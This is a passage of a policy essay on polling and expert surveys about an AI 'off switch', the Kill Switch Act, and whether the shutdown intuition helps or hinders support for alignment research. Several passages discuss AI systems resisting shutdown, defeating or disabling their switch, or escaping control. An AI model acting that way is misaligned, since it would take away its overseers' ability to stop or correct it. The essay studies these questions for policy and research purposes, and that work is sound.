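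## Whether the intuition helps or hinders support for alignment work

If Congress or a state legislature passes a shutdown rule, most voters will probably approve. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulating advanced AI as well as polling on it, asked 1,007 likely US voters whether they agreed with three statements:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree |
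|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 88% | 83% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it | 84% | 7% | 87% | 82% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 84% | 83% |

The institute ran the survey on June 10 and 11, just before the government's order to Anthropic and a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so people weren't reacting to either event.

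These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. For most of its policy questions, the institute made people choose between two options and attached the strongest objection to each, but it used a plain agree-or-disagree format for these three. The off-switch statement also didn't mention how the switch would work, who would press it or what it would cost, so people had little reason to object.

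Other answers in the same survey depended heavily on the alternative offered. When people had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent did. The institute didn't test the off switch against alternatives in this way. In the closest comparison, between no regulation and standards that included guardrails against AI evading human control, 78 per cent chose the standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The 78 per cent figure, still a very large majority, is a better guide than 86 per cent to how voters would feel about an actual shutdown rule.

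Support also holds up when pollsters mention a downside. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. But many people would welcome slower development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 per cent held that view. People might answer differently if asked about losing a service they use every day.

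### Fear of AI and support for a ban

Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults Politico surveyed in September saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity. Klaassen and Frazier give the figure as six in ten. The parties differed only modestly, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's taking this view. They differed more on whether to pause development, which 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted.

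In another September poll, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported it, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. According to the site, the ban would cover programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Supporters were therefore willing to ban the kind of machine that, according to the unplug argument, people could control by switching it off.

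Two-thirds of voters do not necessarily prefer a ban to an off switch. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a different ban, a temporary one on anything more powerful than today's systems, support fell sharply once people could choose safety standards instead. Many people who tell pollsters they support a ban may mean that somebody should do something. A poll that made voters choose between the Sanders–Casar bill and Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act would be much more informative.

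People may also want an off switch for reasons other than worry that an AI system will resist its operators. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. An off switch is useful against a criminal who rents a hosted model, because the company can cut off the account. Someone worried about this kind of misuse has good reason to want a shutdown rule but no particular reason to care whether an AI system would cooperate with it.

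### Whether people think a switch already exists

None of these polls shows how many people *believe* in the off switch. Someone might ask for a guaranteed switch because they think there isn't one, or because they assume there is one and want to keep it.

The nearest measure for the public is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The 2023 statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Of the people who gave reasons for disagreeing, 8.8 per cent mentioned that AI would be under human control and so would pose no threat. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent of Americans had agreed with the statement. If the two samples were comparable, fewer than 4 per cent of the public would have volunteered this reason.

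That suggests the unplug argument is not the main thing keeping the public from worrying. But far more people could assume AI can be switched off than say so, because people mention only what comes to mind. Someone who says climate change is more urgent may also assume, without thinking about it, that engineers can turn a computer off.

Familiarity with AI might strengthen the assumption that it can simply be switched off, without making that assumption better informed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and asked them to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Among people who used AI every day, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but daily users averaged 49 per cent correct, compared with 48 per cent for all respondents. If respondents had to answer every question, guessing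 would have done as well. None of the published results concerns off switches, but people who close a chatbot every evening regularly see AI stop when told to, and may generalise from that.

Beliefs about the danger may also have little effect on what people do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of all voters polled listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter both thought extinction likely and left AI off the list, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and listed AI. That is around 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with around 5 per cent of everyone else, and rounding alone could explain the gap.

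If those figures are right, persuading someone that AI is likely to kill everybody barely changes their political priorities, so persuading them that the off switch might fail probably wouldn't change them much by itself. Campaigners need to change what people demand from politicians, and worry alone doesn't seem to do that.

### What AI experts believe

Severin Field surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of the 1,090 people who received the survey, 111 with training or experience in machine learning answered. It included nine statements based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Thirty-five per cent of respondents agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

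This fits Russell's impression in 2019 that the argument was common among researchers, although most of Field's experts did not endorse it. The word "always" may have put some of them off, since a person could reject the statement and still think that switching off an AI would work nearly every time.

Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe was overstated and that people could turn the systems off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert's view of the off switch is therefore usually part of a broader view of AI, and rebutting only the off-switch argument may leave the rest of that view unchanged.

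Many of the experts didn't know about instrumental convergence, the standard rebuttal to the off-switch argument. Only 21 per cent said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which the detailed results contradict.) Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

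Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That may be true, but these numbers can't establish it. Only about a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well, so 15 per cent of them is three or four people. Some of those who knew it were professional safety researchers, recruited mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven answered. If all seven knew the term and rejected the statement, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

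The causation could also run the other way. People who already think AI is dangerous read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who think of AI as a tool have little reason to. Experts who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, of over 4,000 researchers, in which other worries were more prominent. But the survey used an open-ended question about what worried them most, so it doesn't show how many relied on an off switch.

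### How the intuition could hinder

Someone who is sure that operators can stop any AI system has no reason to fund research into whether systems will comply, or to support a law about it. Trump answered a question about guardrails by citing his "little gear", as though it made further guardrails unnecessary.

Polls taken after Trump spoke at the start of September show that the reassuring message was not winning. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and in October Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. However, these polls can't isolate the effect of his remark, because several AI researchers had issued alarming public warnings in the meantime and few Americans watch GB News.

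The argument may matter more when it convinces a senator or the head of a research fund than when it convinces voters, because an official or funder who thinks the problem is solved can block a bill or a grant whatever voters think. Field's results suggest that if such a person asked a machine-learning expert for advice, there would be about a one in three chance of the expert saying that people can always turn AI off.

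The idea can also make concern look foolish. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen begin their Washington Examiner article with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and changed the passwords on its own servers. They trace the campaign for a kill switch to such scenarios and comment that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". A requirement to be able to suspend accounts and stop inference is dull and easy to defend, but once it is called a "kill switch", critics can attack the science fiction scenario instead. Gates did something similar when he said the discussion showed how nontechnical people were.

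So far, most of the public doesn't seem to share this contempt. In Politico's poll, only 26 per cent thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. Ridicule is more likely to influence engineers and officials, who care about seeming technically competent.

A subtler danger is that people treat the switch as a substitute for alignment research. Wintermeier's *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* calls the idea seductive but argues that the metaphor hides how AI models work and how they get out of control. Perez objects that the phrase conceals legal choices. A legislature could pass a shutdown rule, announce that AI now has an off switch and move on, even though the rule secured only REACH and some of WILL. The Kill Switch Act would allow this because it requires no test against a system that resists.

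In the Senate, Rand Paul and John Kennedy treated a study of the risks and an off switch as alternatives, although a sensible policy would include both. Their exchange is a small sign that the off-switch idea competes with alignment work for support.

Voters don't appear to think an off switch is enough. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 per cent wanted the switch and 82 per cent wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, so at least 68 per cent must have wanted both. Some of those people would have agreed with anything, which weakens the evidence, but it still counts against the view that wanting a switch makes people complacent.

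### How it could help

Most people understand an off switch more easily than they understand alignment. Feldgoise and colleagues introduce the subject to policymakers through refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. A discussion that starts with an off switch can quickly reach the difficult questions. George Stephanopoulos raised NON-INTERFERENCE with a single question to Eric Schmidt, which would have taken him much longer if he had started from a definition of alignment.

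ControlAI uses the off switch to introduce more ambitious policies. In an essay on the subject written before the 2026 bill, it complains that developers have no easy way to "pull the plug". It also wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use for AI, and compares this to controlling the uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Few voters would think of such a cap themselves, but a reader who already accepts that people must be able to stop these systems may be more receptive to it.

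ControlAI's Connor Leahy likewise welcomed the Kill Switch Act only as a first step. It is unclear whether the Act would lead to stronger rules. They would be easier to add once companies have built shutdown controls and officials have learned to use them, but the Act could also satisfy the demand that produced it and reduce the pressure to go further. Leahy's qualification is useful because a legislator who hears it can't later say that campaigners promised a complete solution.

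Supporters also say, correctly, that an off switch appeals to both parties. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the Kill Switch Act, and the AI Policy Institute found a gap of only 5 percentage points between the parties' voters on the off switch. But the gap was 1 point for the statement about demonstrating control before building AI smarter than humans. That statement is closer to what alignment researchers want, and nearly as many people agreed with it overall, a difference within the survey's margin of error. The familiar phrase therefore added little or no support in this survey. Campaigners may not need it to win voters' agreement, though it might still help hold people's attention.

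Agreement between the parties could also disappear. The Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent. Despite this reversal, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

The best argument that the intuition helps is that if voters demand a guaranteed off switch, somebody has to show that it works. Nobody can do that for a capable AI system without knowing how the system behaves when people try to stop it. A legislator who started out wanting an off switch would then have a reason to fund experiments like those of Biyani and colleagues, and research into designs that don't resist shutdown. Chemical plant operators already test their emergency systems regularly, because a system left idle for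 years may fail when they need it.

The demand for a guaranteed off switch leads companies to fund alignment research if legislators require them to demonstrate a shutdown to an independent examiner, including with a model that has a reason to resist. If companies can comply by describing the switch in a document, the demand produces only paperwork.

### When the rebuttal claims too much

Thorstad has the opposite worry. If people hear that any advanced AI *will* resist being switched off, researchers may focus on preventing a problem that is less likely than they think, and developers may accept designs with a high safety tax. They might also neglect simpler remedies, such as clearer shutdown instructions.

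The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the closely related claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But the claim may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's goals, people can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

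On that account, the usual rebuttal is most persuasive about extremely powerful future systems and least persuasive about the ones people use now. If campaigners ignore this difference, critics can reply that nobody reported any resistance from Anthropic's models when the company withdrew them in June. Someone who had heard that advanced AI always fights back could then reasonably conclude that the whole concern was exaggerated, even though part of it is not.

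Thorstad's worry has limits, because finding out how often and why models resist shutdown is alignment research, and concern about the off switch is part of the reason people fund it. Even an exaggerated rebuttal to "just unplug it" could have led to the careful experiments that corrected it. The harm is clearer when researchers commit to an expensive solution before measuring the problem.

### Support for a mandate and support for research

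"Does the intuition help?" has no single answer, because it can raise support for a shutdown mandate and lower support for research at the same time. What it does depends on exactly what a person believes:

| Belief about the off switch | Reason to support a shutdown mandate | Reason to support research on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One exists and will always work | Weak | Weak |
| One doesn't exist, but engineers could easily build it | Strong | Weak |
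| People can build one, but a capable system might defeat it | Strong | Strong |
| No switch could ever stop an advanced system | Weak | Strong only if research could change that |

Trump's remark belongs in the top row. Many of the 86 per cent who want a guaranteed switch may be in the row below it, which would make them allies of Lieu and Moran but not yet of alignment researchers. Campaigners for research have to persuade them that a capable system might defeat its switch. If campaigners overstate this argument, they risk pushing people into the bottom row, where a shutdown law seems pointless and a ban the only option.

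Pollsters have measured support for mandates much more thoroughly than support for research, and none of the results above is about funding for alignment research. The closest result comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey, in which 67 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans wanted Congress to authorise a federal AI testing office. That is about 20 points below support for the off switch, but the questions were different, and an office that tests models would not necessarily study how to make them comply.

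A mandate can be worth having even if it does nothing for research. Colgan and colleagues argue that cutting the power would be most wanted when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. The same is probably true of shutdown rules in general, because weaker systems hardly need a special law and a far more capable one might already have escaped or disabled its switch. Research on compliance matters most for those more capable systems, so campaigners who expect them soon should worry more about the second row of the table than those who don't.

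### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read the unplug argument or its rebuttal. Field came closest. After the experts rated the nine statements, Field randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings and asked them to rate the statements again. One reading was by Russell, about the danger of misaligned AI, and another was an ordinary news article that avoided the subject. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

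Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but it is at least as likely that the experiment was too small to detect a change. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each. If Field had compared only the final answers of two groups that size, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a reading's effect only if it changed the average answer about the off switch by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Using people's first answers as a baseline would make smaller changes detectable, but a five-minute text rarely moves experts anywhere near 1.1 points. None of the readings was meant to test the unplug argument in particular.

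A better experiment would divide members of the public into five groups:

| Group | What people read | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | A neutral article about AI | Provides the baseline |
| B | The unplug argument | Compared with A, whether the argument reassures people |
| C | The argument and an accurate rebuttal | Compared with B, whether the rebuttal undoes that |
| D | The argument and a claim that advanced AI is certain to resist | Compared with C, whether exaggeration helps |
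| E | An invented report that the law now requires an off switch | Compared with A, whether a switch replaces research in people's minds |

All participants would then say how likely they thought it was that people could stop a dangerous AI system, and whether they supported a shutdown law that might sometimes interrupt services they used. They would also divide a fixed research budget between studying whether AI systems obey shutdown orders and several unrelated projects. To encourage sincere answers to the budget question, the researchers could donate real money according to the choices of a few randomly selected participants. They would repeat all the questions a month later, because an effect that fades in a week is of little use to a campaign, and would tell group E that its report was invented.

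Reliably detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in support for the law would require nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 7,800 in all. That is large for a survey experiment, but a polling organisation could easily manage it. If group B gave less to research than group A, the intuition would hinder research, even if support for the law went up. If group E gave less than group A, campaigners for a shutdown law would have a reason to ask for research money in the same bill.

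The results would apply to the public, which already favours an off switch by a wide margin. Legislators and their advisers have more influence over research budgets but are much harder to recruit in large numbers. Researchers could offer them a shorter version of the study, with only the neutral article, the argument and the accurate rebuttal, but a few hundred replies would be enough to detect only large effects.
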